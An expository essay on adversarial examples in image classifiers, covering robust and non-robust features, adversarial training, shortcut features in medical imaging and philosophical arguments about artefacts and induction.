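# Separating legitimate from illegitimate predictive features as a defence against adversarial attacks

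## Adversarial examples and the features a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list (for example "dog", "stop sign" or a person's name). The image classifiers discussed here are mostly deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations controlled by many adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train the network on labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a dog looks like. They choose a loss function that measures how wrong the network's answer is on each example, then run gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. The network can learn any pattern in the images that helps lower the loss, even one that a person would never notice.

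An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong but a person still judges it the same way. The usual method, as the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, is to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to an image's pixels, which shows how to change the image so that the network does worse. Training uses the gradient of the same loss with respect to the network's parameters to improve its performance on the image.

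One obvious defence is to let a classifier use only the patterns it should, and remove those an attacker can exploit. Two example attacks will make it easier to follow the definitions needed to state this defence precisely.

### A panda and a pair of glasses

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. In their best-known demonstration, which Communications of the ACM recounts, a yellow school bus became an ostrich after pixel changes too small for a person to see. Their search for each perturbation was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

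$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. The method changes every pixel's value by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction would increase the loss. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, it changed the classification given by GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, describes the picture that made the method famous, a panda that the network first labelled correctly and then labelled a gibbon after a change no person could detect.

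In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a face recogniser with glasses worn in front of a camera. They computed a coloured pattern for the front of the frames, printed it for about 22 cents and stuck it on a real pair. The recogniser identified Bhagavatula, a woman, as Sharif, a man, in 88% of the images taken of her wearing the glasses. However, the team had trained the recogniser themselves on ten people, knew all its parameters, and took the pictures at a fixed distance in a room without exterior windows. When they also required a minimum confidence score before the recogniser named anybody, the rate fell to 75%. Success rates across their six attempts to impersonate a particular person ranged from 16% to 100%.

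Both attacks rest on assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change, which security researchers call a threat model. Sharif and colleagues assume that the attacker arrives after training and so cannot tamper with the training data, knows the network's architecture and parameters (a "white-box" attacker), and controls her own appearance but not the lighting or the camera. In the panda attack, the attacker edits the digital file directly and may alter every pixel, but only slightly. The largest change that a threat model allows is the perturbation budget, usually written ε. For the panda, the budget limits the change to any single pixel. The glasses would exceed that limit, because they may recolour about 6% of the image in any printable colour, but the attacker may not change the rest of the image.

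Given a threat model, a classifier can be scored on both clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy, the share on inputs attacked within the budget. The two can differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the digits. After an attack with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, it misclassified 99%, although people can still read the digits easily. The fast gradient sign method finds the worst perturbation exactly for a linear model of this kind, so the classifier's robust accuracy was 1%, compared with a clean accuracy of 98.4%.

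### What counts as a feature

The most widely used technical definitions of features come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and a data distribution D over pairs of an input x and its label y. A feature is any function f from inputs to real numbers. This is much broader than the everyday sense, in which a dog's features include its ears and tail. A function that calculates how furry an image is counts as a feature, and so does a weighted sum of nine hundred scattered pixels, even if no one could name what it measures. For convenience, they shift and scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data.

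A feature is ρ-useful, for some number ρ greater than zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \;\ge\; \rho$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the data distribution. The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature's sign agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees, so the condition requires the feature to point the right way on average, by a margin of at least ρ. (A feature that reliably points the wrong way is no loss, since its negative is useful.)

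A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\Big] \;\ge\; \gamma$$

Here δ is a perturbation, Δ(x) is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows on x, and "inf" picks the most damaging one. To pass this test, a feature must still correlate positively with the label, on average, after an attacker has applied the worst allowed perturbation to each input separately. A useful, non-robust feature passes the test for usefulness but fails this one, so an allowed perturbation can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. In Communications of the ACM, Ilyas illustrates the difference by contrasting a dog's floppy ear, which survives small changes to the pixels, with a very faint pattern that happens to predict the class.

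Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbations an attacker can make, so a claim that a feature is "non-robust" should specify them. Suppose every animal comes with two measurements, and dogs (+1) and cats (−1) are equally common. The first measurement is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. The second is +0.01 for every dog and −0.01 for every cat, and multiplying it by 100 gives a feature with unit variance. The first feature has a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the second has a usefulness of 1, which makes it the better predictor. If an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.1, the first feature's usefulness falls at worst to 0.7, so it remains robust. The second feature's usefulness can fall by 100 × 0.1 = 10, from 1 to −9, at which point it predicts the wrong label for every animal. If the attacker could shift each measurement by only 0.005, the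 second feature would lose at most 0.5 and would also count as robust.

Under these definitions, the sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile one that predicts nothing can also qualify as useful and non-robust, even though its predictive part is robust. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, crediting the researcher Gabriel Goh, and argue that their experiments rule out such combinations as the explanation for their results.

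### What training rewards

Standard training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss on the data as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,]$$

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, changes one thing:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\Big]$$

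As before, θ is the parameters, D the data distribution, L the loss, and δ a perturbation from the allowed set Δ(x). The attacker solves the inner "max" by finding the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer "min" by finding parameters that keep the loss low despite that perturbation. Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, which takes many small fast-gradient-sign steps and moves the image back inside the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. The network then trains on the perturbed images in place of the originals.

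To see what standard training does with features, take the simple classifier that Ilyas and colleagues use. It multiplies each feature f by a weight w_f, adds the results and a constant b, and answers with the sign of the total. Their simplest loss is minus the label times that total. Averaged over the data, it comes to

$$-\,b\,\mathbb{E}[y] \;-\; \sum_f w_f \,\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]$$

Each feature enters this expression through a single number, 𝔼[y·f(x)], which is its usefulness. Its robustness appears nowhere. In the example of the dogs and cats, if the weights have to be non-negative and add up to 1, standard training puts all of the weight on the faint measurement, because 1 is more than 0.8. The result has a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of zero. Adversarial training compares 0.7 with −9, puts all the weight on the cruder measurement, and gets 90% on both counts.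 (Adversarial training costs some clean accuracy on real photographs as well.)

Whatever loss L it uses, the standard objective evaluates L only at inputs from the data distribution, never at x + δ. Two networks that agree on every natural image therefore receive the same score, even if they behave very differently a tiny distance away. A preference for robust features would have to come from elsewhere, such as the architecture or an extra penalty in the objective. When Szegedy and colleagues put an extreme penalty on large weights in a linear digit classifier, the average distortion an attack needed rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but the error on ordinary test digits rose from 7.4% to 20%.

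### From faults of the model to features of the data

Early explanations attributed adversarial examples to flaws in the network. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that these examples occupy pockets of the input space so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet packed as densely as the rational numbers among the reals, so that one lies close to nearly every image. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks were too linear, rather than too irregular. If a unit multiplies n inputs by weights of average magnitude m and adds the results, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so a shift of 0.007 per value, too small to see, increases the sum by more than a thousand times m.

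Both accounts had to explain transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of 60,000 handwritten digits into halves and trained a network on each. At the smallest distortion that fooled the first network every time, the examples fooled the second only 5.9% of the time. Enlarging the distortion by more than half raised that rate to 43%, while random noise of the same size caused errors only 2.7% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues later averaged the outputs of twelve networks, on the theory that the networks' individual errors would cancel out. An attack built against just one of the twelve still caused errors on 87.9% of inputs.

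Overfitting, in which a model memorises accidents of its own training set, does not easily explain numbers like these, because two networks trained on entirely separate images should not memorise the same accidents. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares the case to hastily written programs, which one would not expect to contain the same bug. A reader of the essay replied that people solving the same coding puzzle often do write the same bug. The reply has some force, because a shared mistake can come from the puzzle or from habits the programmers have in common. Similarly, mistakes shared by networks could come from the data or the training procedure.

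Goodfellow and colleagues had already partly attributed adversarial examples to the data. They proposed that different networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from it. When a deep network and a simple linear one both erred on an adversarial example, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Later evidence went against the linear part of the theory. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in one region where the network behaves linearly, and found that they did not. The networks were also markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

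Ilyas and colleagues kept the idea that networks learn a shared task, but not the idea that a fault makes them vulnerable. They argue that the data contain patterns that really do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Any network trained only for accuracy will learn many of these patterns, and different networks will learn similar ones, so an attack that reverses a pattern will work on every network that relies on it. Their main evidence was that networks trained only on adversarial examples, with labels that look wrong to a person, classified ordinary photographs well. They accept that some adversarial examples exploit no predictive feature.

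More recent work supports the existence of transfer but suggests that it is uneven and hard to predict. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) found some transfer between all the models it compared, but the rate for one pair was 0.6%. Its measure counts every error on an attacked input, so even that figure may include mistakes the second model would have made anyway. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, which concluded that it is hardly ever possible to predict reliably whether a given example will fool an unseen model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made on ordinary ones, and attributes this to the meaningful visual features that many networks share. It also finds strong transfer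 between ordinary networks of closely related design. Transfer is therefore good evidence that two models have something in common, but it does not establish that they share a faint pattern invisible to people, or that what they share comes from the data alone.

### The task

If a classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples comes from predictive features, someone has to choose which of them it should rely on, whereas a defect in the network could be repaired without changing the information it uses. Discarding all non-robust features is one option, but it loses real information about the label. Buckner suggests sorting non-robust features into kinds and working out which to discard and which to keep.

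A defender might use causal discovery, a family of methods for inferring from data which variables influence which, to keep the features that have a causal tie to the label. Alternatively, a defender might inspect the trained network to work out what each of its features responds to, and have a person remove the illegitimate ones.

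## Deciding which predictive features are legitimate

Usefulness and robustness describe how a feature behaves, and leave open whether a classifier ought to rely on it. A defender who wants to keep the legitimate features has to choose a criterion of legitimacy before sorting anything. At least five candidates are plausible:

- Robustness: the feature stays correlated with the correct label under every perturbation that a stated threat model allows.
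- Human recognition: people can notice the feature in the input and describe it.
- Causation: the feature measures a cause or an effect of whatever the label records. The relation has to hold in the world, as it does between an infection and a shadow on a lung. Inside the network, every feature it uses has some effect on the output.
- Stability: the correlation with the label persists when conditions change, for example at a new hospital or with a new camera.
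- Purpose: relying on the feature serves what the system is for, in the judgement of the people responsible for it.

Researchers can measure whether a feature is robust and stable once they have listed the perturbations and conditions that count. Testing whether people recognise a feature requires experiments with human participants, and testing whether it is causal requires interventions or causal-discovery methods that make their own assumptions. Measurement can't settle whether a feature fits the intended purpose, so someone has to decide.

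### Three hard cases from medicine

Medical networks have found features that specialists did not know about, so they are good test cases. The three studies below report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that supplied none of the training images. Radiologists do no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

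The team then tried to work out what the networks were using, mostly by ruling things out. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, where bone shows up, hardly changed performance. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They could even predict race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. However, the AUC dropped to 0.75 after training on data with an equal distribution of disease. This fits poorly with the other results, and the article does not discuss it.

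Later work suggests that models recognise race partly from how hospitals make the scans. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports this effect in chest x-rays. For heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks drew mostly on fat under the skin and on image artefacts, and that they still predicted race accurately after the researchers removed the heart from the images. For heart ultrasound, however, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of age and sex carried over between institutions but predictions of race did not, and that the race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between the groups.

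Predicting sex from retinal photographs is a less contentious case. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two validation sets. One consisted mostly of White volunteers in the UK, the other mostly of Hispanic patients at American diabetes screenings. Both populations had also supplied training images, so this did not test the networks on unfamiliar clinics. To locate the feature, the team trained smaller networks that produce heat maps of the regions they weigh most. Ophthalmologists who examined 100 images found that the maps for sex mainly marked the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This narrows down where the feature is, at least for the smaller networks, but the team could not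 identify what it is.

The third case concerns features of an X-ray that identify the hospital where it was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, though most other regions also indicated the hospital.

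Those heat maps do not show that the pneumonia network used the tokens. The evidence that it did is indirect and comes from an experiment on the training data. Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the AUC was 0.739 on their own test images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. Still, a network that used only the lungs would have been unlikely to improve on the two hospitals' images when the division of cases changed.

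The comparison of criteria below assumes that each feature appears in a diagnostic system. Several entries are judgements that a reader could dispute.

| Criterion | Race, in a network that finds disease on chest X-rays | Sex, in a network that estimates heart risk from retinas | Hospital markings, in a network that detects pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Untested against attack; survives filtering, weakened by noise and blur | Untested | A metal token survives faint pixel changes, but not an attacker who can add a token |
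| Human recognition | No | No | Yes for the token, no for most other traces |
| Causation | Unclear, since nobody knows what the pattern measures | Probably, since sex affects anatomy and heart risk | No; the link comes from which patients each hospital scans |
| Stability | Race stays readable across hospitals; its link with disease may shift | Similar in two populations | No |
| Purpose | Normally no | Yes; standard risk calculators already use sex | No |

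A defender who kept only recognisable features would keep the metal token and discard the sex signal, even though sex bears on heart risk. Keeping only features that stay readable across hospitals would remove the token but might leave race in.

Zech and colleagues mention another case, the chest tube, which can meet every criterion except purpose. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show one. The tube is easy to see, too large for a faint perturbation to erase, a result of the diagnosed condition, and present at every hospital that treats the condition this way. A network that only detects tubes could therefore score well at one hospital after another. In an emergency department, it would miss the patients who still need the diagnosis because they have not yet had a tube inserted.

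The chest tube does fail the test of stability in the emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated, but a defender would think to include untreated patients in the conditions to test only after considering what the network is for. Calling both hospital tokens and chest tubes "spurious" hides this dependence on the task. If a spurious feature is one whose correlation with the label fails when conditions change, the token is spurious between hospitals and the tube is not. The tube is also not spurious if the word means "without a causal tie to the label". It is a bad feature because the task is to find the disease before anyone has treated it.

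The same feature can also be legitimate in one system and illegitimate in another, depending on each system's purpose. Race is usually unwanted in a diagnostic network, and MIT News (2024) reported that the networks best at predicting demographics also showed the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. Yet Gichoya and colleagues want medical datasets to record race, because hospitals need it to audit their networks for such gaps. Unfamiliar features can help patients, too. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays, which offered a way to reduce previously unexplained racial disparities in pain.

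Deciding what a network is for does not locate the feature within it, however. Gichoya and colleagues failed to isolate race in their images, and concluded that it could be impossible to make a network "colour-blind" by removing the relevant features.

### Signal, noise and artefacts

When nobody can recognise a predictive feature, it is tempting to treat it either as noise that the network has memorised or as a real property of the world that people cannot see. Buckner argues that this leaves out a possibility. His argument runs roughly as follows:

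1. Many of the features that attackers exploit predict the correct label on new, unaltered images, so they are not random noise.
2. A predictive pattern need not be inherent in the data either. It may be an artefact, a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between a processing method and the world.
3. Artefacts can predict well and still mislead people who do not know their origin.
4. People who do know an artefact's origin can remove it or put it to use.
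5. Deep networks plausibly produce artefacts of their own.
6. The fact that people cannot recognise a feature does not show that it is an artefact, because human perception has limits.
7. Until researchers understand where these features come from, it is therefore a mistake to discard them all, and also a mistake to rely on them blindly.

The Doppler shift is an artefact that can both mislead and inform. A train's horn sounds higher as the train approaches and lower as it leaves, so a naive listener may conclude that the horn has changed. Weather forecasters know where the shift comes from and use it to estimate the speed of an approaching source. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), a longer version of the argument, adds an example from Buckner's own cycling. Sunlight flickering through the trees of one German forest reliably gave him a migraine aura,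 a jagged pattern in the visual field. During his time in Germany, the aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a property of the forest.

The example closest to machine learning is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal with a Fourier series, which is a sum of smooth waves of different frequencies. For a signal that switches abruptly between −1 and +1, the sum of the first N waves is

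$$S_N(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

where x is the position within a cycle of length 2π. Just after the signal switches to +1, the sum overshoots. It peaks at x = π/(2N), so five waves produce a peak of 1.182 one twentieth of a cycle after the switch, and 125 waves produce a peak of 1.179 one five-hundredth of a cycle after it. Adding waves pushes the overshoot closer to the switch but does not get rid of it. Its height settles at about 9% of the size of the jump. The overshoot is thus an excellent guide to where the signal jumps and a poor guide to the signal's value there.

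Buckner imagines two uses of this on a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Someone who wants the frequency of the heartbeat may welcome the overshoot, because it accentuates the changes that separate the systolic part of the rhythm (the heart contracting) from the diastolic part (the heart relaxing). Someone who wants the signal's voltage, in order to calibrate a pacemaker, could make a serious mistake. A jump from 0 to 1 millivolt would read as roughly 1.09. (Real heart signals have steep slopes instead of true jumps, so the number is idealised.)

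Buckner infers from cases like this that whether something is an artefact can depend on the purpose. That follows if artefacts are unwanted by definition, as they often are in information science. By that definition, the lens flares that the director J. J. Abrams deliberately put into his *Star Trek* film are not artefacts. But Buckner starts by defining artefacts by their origin. The overshoot is then an artefact in both uses, and the purpose decides only whether to exploit it. The definition by origin suits a defender better because it keeps the factual question of where a pattern came from separate from the decision about whether a system may use it.

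The weakest premise is that classifiers produce artefacts. Buckner's evidence comes from networks that generate images, early versions of which left checkerboard patterns in their output. Researchers traced these patterns to the interaction between a setting called stride length and the statistics of the input, and found ways to reduce them. Classifiers instead go from image to label, and Buckner claims only that something similar is possible in them, "perhaps even likely". If he is right, shared artefacts could also help explain why adversarial attacks transfer between networks of similar design.

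The X-ray studies lend some support to the claim that knowing an artefact's origin helps, although their artefacts came from the scanner, not the network. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* identified the influence of the scanner settings, then reduced a bias towards missing disease in underserved groups by mitigating that influence.

Buckner supports the premise about human limits with the example of bird vision. Many animals have four types of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three, so plumage that looks drab to a person may be vivid to a bird choosing a mate. These extra colours are real properties of the plumage, but a rule that discarded every feature people cannot see would discard them.

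### Grue, and why human perception seems a safe guide

Even so, most people would trust a feature they can see over one they cannot. Buckner connects this preference with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction".

A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future date t or blue after t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. These observations fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses disagree about what colour emeralds will be after t. Scientists take the first seriously and ignore the second, and Goodman asked what justifies this.

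Mentioning a date in its definition does not make "grue" defective, because which definitions mention a date depends on which words one starts with. Suppose "bleen" describes things that are blue before t or green after it. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue before t, and bleen afterwards", so to that person "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. Goodman found no difference of this kind that held regardless of which pair of words one started with. He concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of classifying, and such habits could be a historical accident.

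A classifier's designer is in the same position when two features agree on every training image.

The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that people prefer "green" because of evolution. In his view, some properties strike people as natural because tracking them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and that success gives people some reason to trust their sense of which things are alike. If Quine is right, a defender has at least a provisional argument for keeping the features people recognise.

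Buckner argues that Quine's reasoning supports starting with natural-seeming features but does not show that unnatural ones are bad guides to the future. He notes that Quine himself expected mature sciences to gradually replace the inborn sense of similarity with whatever features make for well-confirmed theories. Humans also faced no evolutionary pressure to solve problems such as how a protein folds. In its first protein-folding competition, the network AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that such networks rely on patterns that are spread along the whole protein chain and that people cannot grasp, much like the non-robust features of image classifiers.

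The weight human perception deserves also depends on where the labels come from. People design stop signs for human drivers, so a car that classifies a sign differently from every driver is wrong, however predictive its features. Whether a patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on human convention. A defender can reasonably require recognisable features for road signs but not for X-rays, because the two systems have different purposes and not because of evolution.

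### What people can recognise

Whether people can recognise a feature has to be tested, and the answer depends on the test. Buckner discusses two experiments that complicate the usual view that adversarial changes mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed et al., 2018) reports perturbations that misled people who saw the images only briefly. People often took one altered picture of a cat for a dog. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) describes showing people adversarial images made by several methods, along with a list of labels, and asking which label a computer would choose. The participants' guesses matched the computer's answers well above chance for most of the images.

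Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture how alike things look to people but have not been trained to distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is. People, for example, can see that a cloud looks like a dog without concluding that it is one.

The experiments support human recognition as a criterion less than they might seem to. Picking the computer's likely answer from a list is much easier than naming what one sees. Someone who would never call a pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus might still choose "school bus" from the options. Beating chance can also be a weak test, since a person choosing between two labels can do it while being wrong on 40% of the images. Buckner describes the pictures in this experiment as "rubbish images", which are nonsense patterns or ordinary images with meaningless patches added. People can easily see those patterns, whereas nobody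 can see the change to the panda. The experiment with limited viewing time is closer to the panda attack, but it may have altered a first impression that a longer look would have corrected.

Researchers can also err in the other direction. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* (Buckner, 2021) uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability. The comparison is unfair if a researcher lets people study an image at leisure and then declares a feature unrecognisable, or assumes without testing that people are immune to it.

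People can also overlook features that are plainly visible. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from those of its emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. They realised only after going through the images by hand that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. The criterion "recognisable by people" is therefore incomplete until it specifies which people, how long they look, what they are asked and whether anyone has pointed the feature out, much as "robust" is incomplete without a perturbation budget.

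### Buckner's divisions and Goh's two types

Buckner proposes sorting features in three steps. The first separates reliably predictive features from unreliable ones, as standard checks on held-out data already do. The second divides the predictive features into those that people can make out, which he equates with robust features, and those that people find inscrutable, which he equates with non-robust ones. The third divides the inscrutable features into artefacts and inherent patterns that only non-human processing can detect. He would treat the artefacts with more suspicion until someone has a theory of their origins.

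Robust features and recognisable features are not always the same. In the dogs and cats example, the faint second measurement counted as robust once the attacker's budget was small enough, though it was no easier to see. With a large enough budget, an attacker could repaint a dog's ears, which would make a recognisable feature non-robust. The scheme also doesn't sort features by purpose. A chest tube is predictive and recognisable, so it would never reach the stage at which Buckner becomes suspicious.

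For the division between artefacts and inherent patterns, Buckner sees a first step in the work of Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, who asked what such features might look like in the simplest case, a weighted sum of pixels. Write a for the list of weights, and divide the sum by its standard deviation over the data, written ‖a‖_Σ, so that the feature has unit variance. If the attacker may change the image by at most ε, then

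$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term on the right is the feature's usefulness, and the second is the damage an attacker can do. When ε limits the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the perturbation, ‖a‖_* is the length of a. The damage is large for features along which natural images vary little, because even a small perturbation is large compared with that variation. Goh plotted both quantities for a standard set of such features on small photographs of trucks and frogs. He found none that was both useful and fragile, so he built some in two ways.

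An ensemble of many weak, fragile features can predict very well on clean images but fail under attack. Suppose it combines 100 features, uncorrelated and at right angles to one another, each with a usefulness of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.1 per unit of length. An attack with ε = 0.2 lowers each feature's usefulness by 0.2/0.1 = 2. Adding the features and rescaling the sum to unit variance gives a usefulness of 100 × 0.09/10 = 0.9 on clean images. The attack still lowers this by 2, to −1.1.

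A containment, which Ilyas and colleagues credited to Goh, combines a robust feature that is predictive with a non-robust feature that predicts nothing. For example, a robust feature might have a usefulness of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 10, so that an attack lowers its usefulness by only 0.02. If it is mixed equally with a feature that predicts nothing and has a standard deviation of 0.1, the rescaled mixture has a usefulness of about 0.57, and an attack lowers that by about 1.41, so the mixture also counts as useful and non-robust.

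Buckner would consider keeping ensembles in science but would regard containments as unwanted artefacts, since a containment, like "grue", is a gerrymandered combination that one could always replace with something at least as predictive. But he mistakenly describes an ensemble as useful and robust, when the feature Goh constructs is useful and non-robust. A scientist who faces no attacker may still have good reason to keep an ensemble, but a security engineer who keeps it also keeps the vulnerability, and cannot replace the ensemble with one of its robust components because it has none.

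The distinction may also be of limited help with real networks. In their reply to Goh, Ilyas and colleagues argue that their experiments rule out containments. An attack on a containment would reverse only the useless half, so a network trained on attacked images with the new labels would attach the robust half to the wrong class and fail on ordinary photographs, but their networks succeeded on them. If they are right, the fragile features that matter in practice resemble ensembles, and Goh's two types do not separate the artefacts among these from the inherent patterns. Goh called it an open problem to find a concise definition of a robust feature that would distinguish ensembles from containments.

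## Testing whether a feature is predictive, fragile or a fault of one model

If a defender can write a feature down as a formula, they can test it directly against the definitions of usefulness and robustness. Usually the defender has only a trained network and an attack that works on it. The attack may have reversed a fragile pattern that does predict the label, or it may have exploited an adversarial bug, a fault of one trained model that corresponds to no predictive feature of the data. Choosing better features does not remove bugs, and the next model will learn a fragile feature again even if the current model's bugs are fixed.

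Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Guessing is right 10% of the time.

### Training on attacked images

Ilyas and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to classify real photographs from adversarial perturbations alone. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph.
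3. Use projected gradient descent to find a perturbation that makes the classifier answer with the target class. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the perturbation's Euclidean length may not exceed 0.5.
4. Relabel the perturbed photograph with its target class. A picture of a dog that the classifier now mistakes for a cat goes into the new dataset as "cat".
5. Train a second classifier from scratch on the new dataset, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

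To a person, the new dataset looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. If the perturbations exploited only bugs in the first classifier, the second classifier would learn patterns that predict nothing in real photographs, and should do no better than chance on them. It classified 63.3% of them correctly when the target labels were random, and 43.7% when each class's target was the next class on the list. The same training on the original photographs gave 95.3%.

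The lower figure is the better evidence, because random targets let robust features leak into the new dataset. Suppose the only classes are cat and dog, a robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random targets, half of the pictures labelled "cat" are cats at 1.1 and half are dogs at −0.9. Their average is 0.1, and the average for "dog" is −0.1, so the feature weakly predicts the new labels in the right direction. If the labels are swapped instead, every picture labelled "cat" is a dog at −0.9, and a network that relied on this feature would classify real cats as dogs.

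In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the leak with ten provably robust linear features. A linear classifier using only those features reached 23.5% accuracy on real photographs when trained on the random-target dataset, but 6.81%, below chance, when trained on the shifted one. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the score Ilyas and colleagues report for a different set of photographs. The leak could account for a larger share of the CIFAR-10 total, which is 63.3%. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since a deep network might extract more from robust features than a linear classifier does.

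The shifted dataset also shows which features the second classifier relied on more. The fragile patterns in each training image match its new label, while the visible contents match its old one. On a real photograph, a classifier that learned the fragile patterns therefore gives the correct class, and one that learned the visible contents gives the next class on the list. Ilyas and colleagues' classifier gave the correct class 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2% of the time. When, as a control, they generated the perturbations with an adversarially trained classifier, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. The effect therefore requires perturbations from a network that uses fragile features.

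They also trained five network designs on the shifted dataset. The designs that learned most from it were also the ones most often fooled by adversarial examples made for the original classifier, as one would expect if adversarial examples transfer because models share fragile features.

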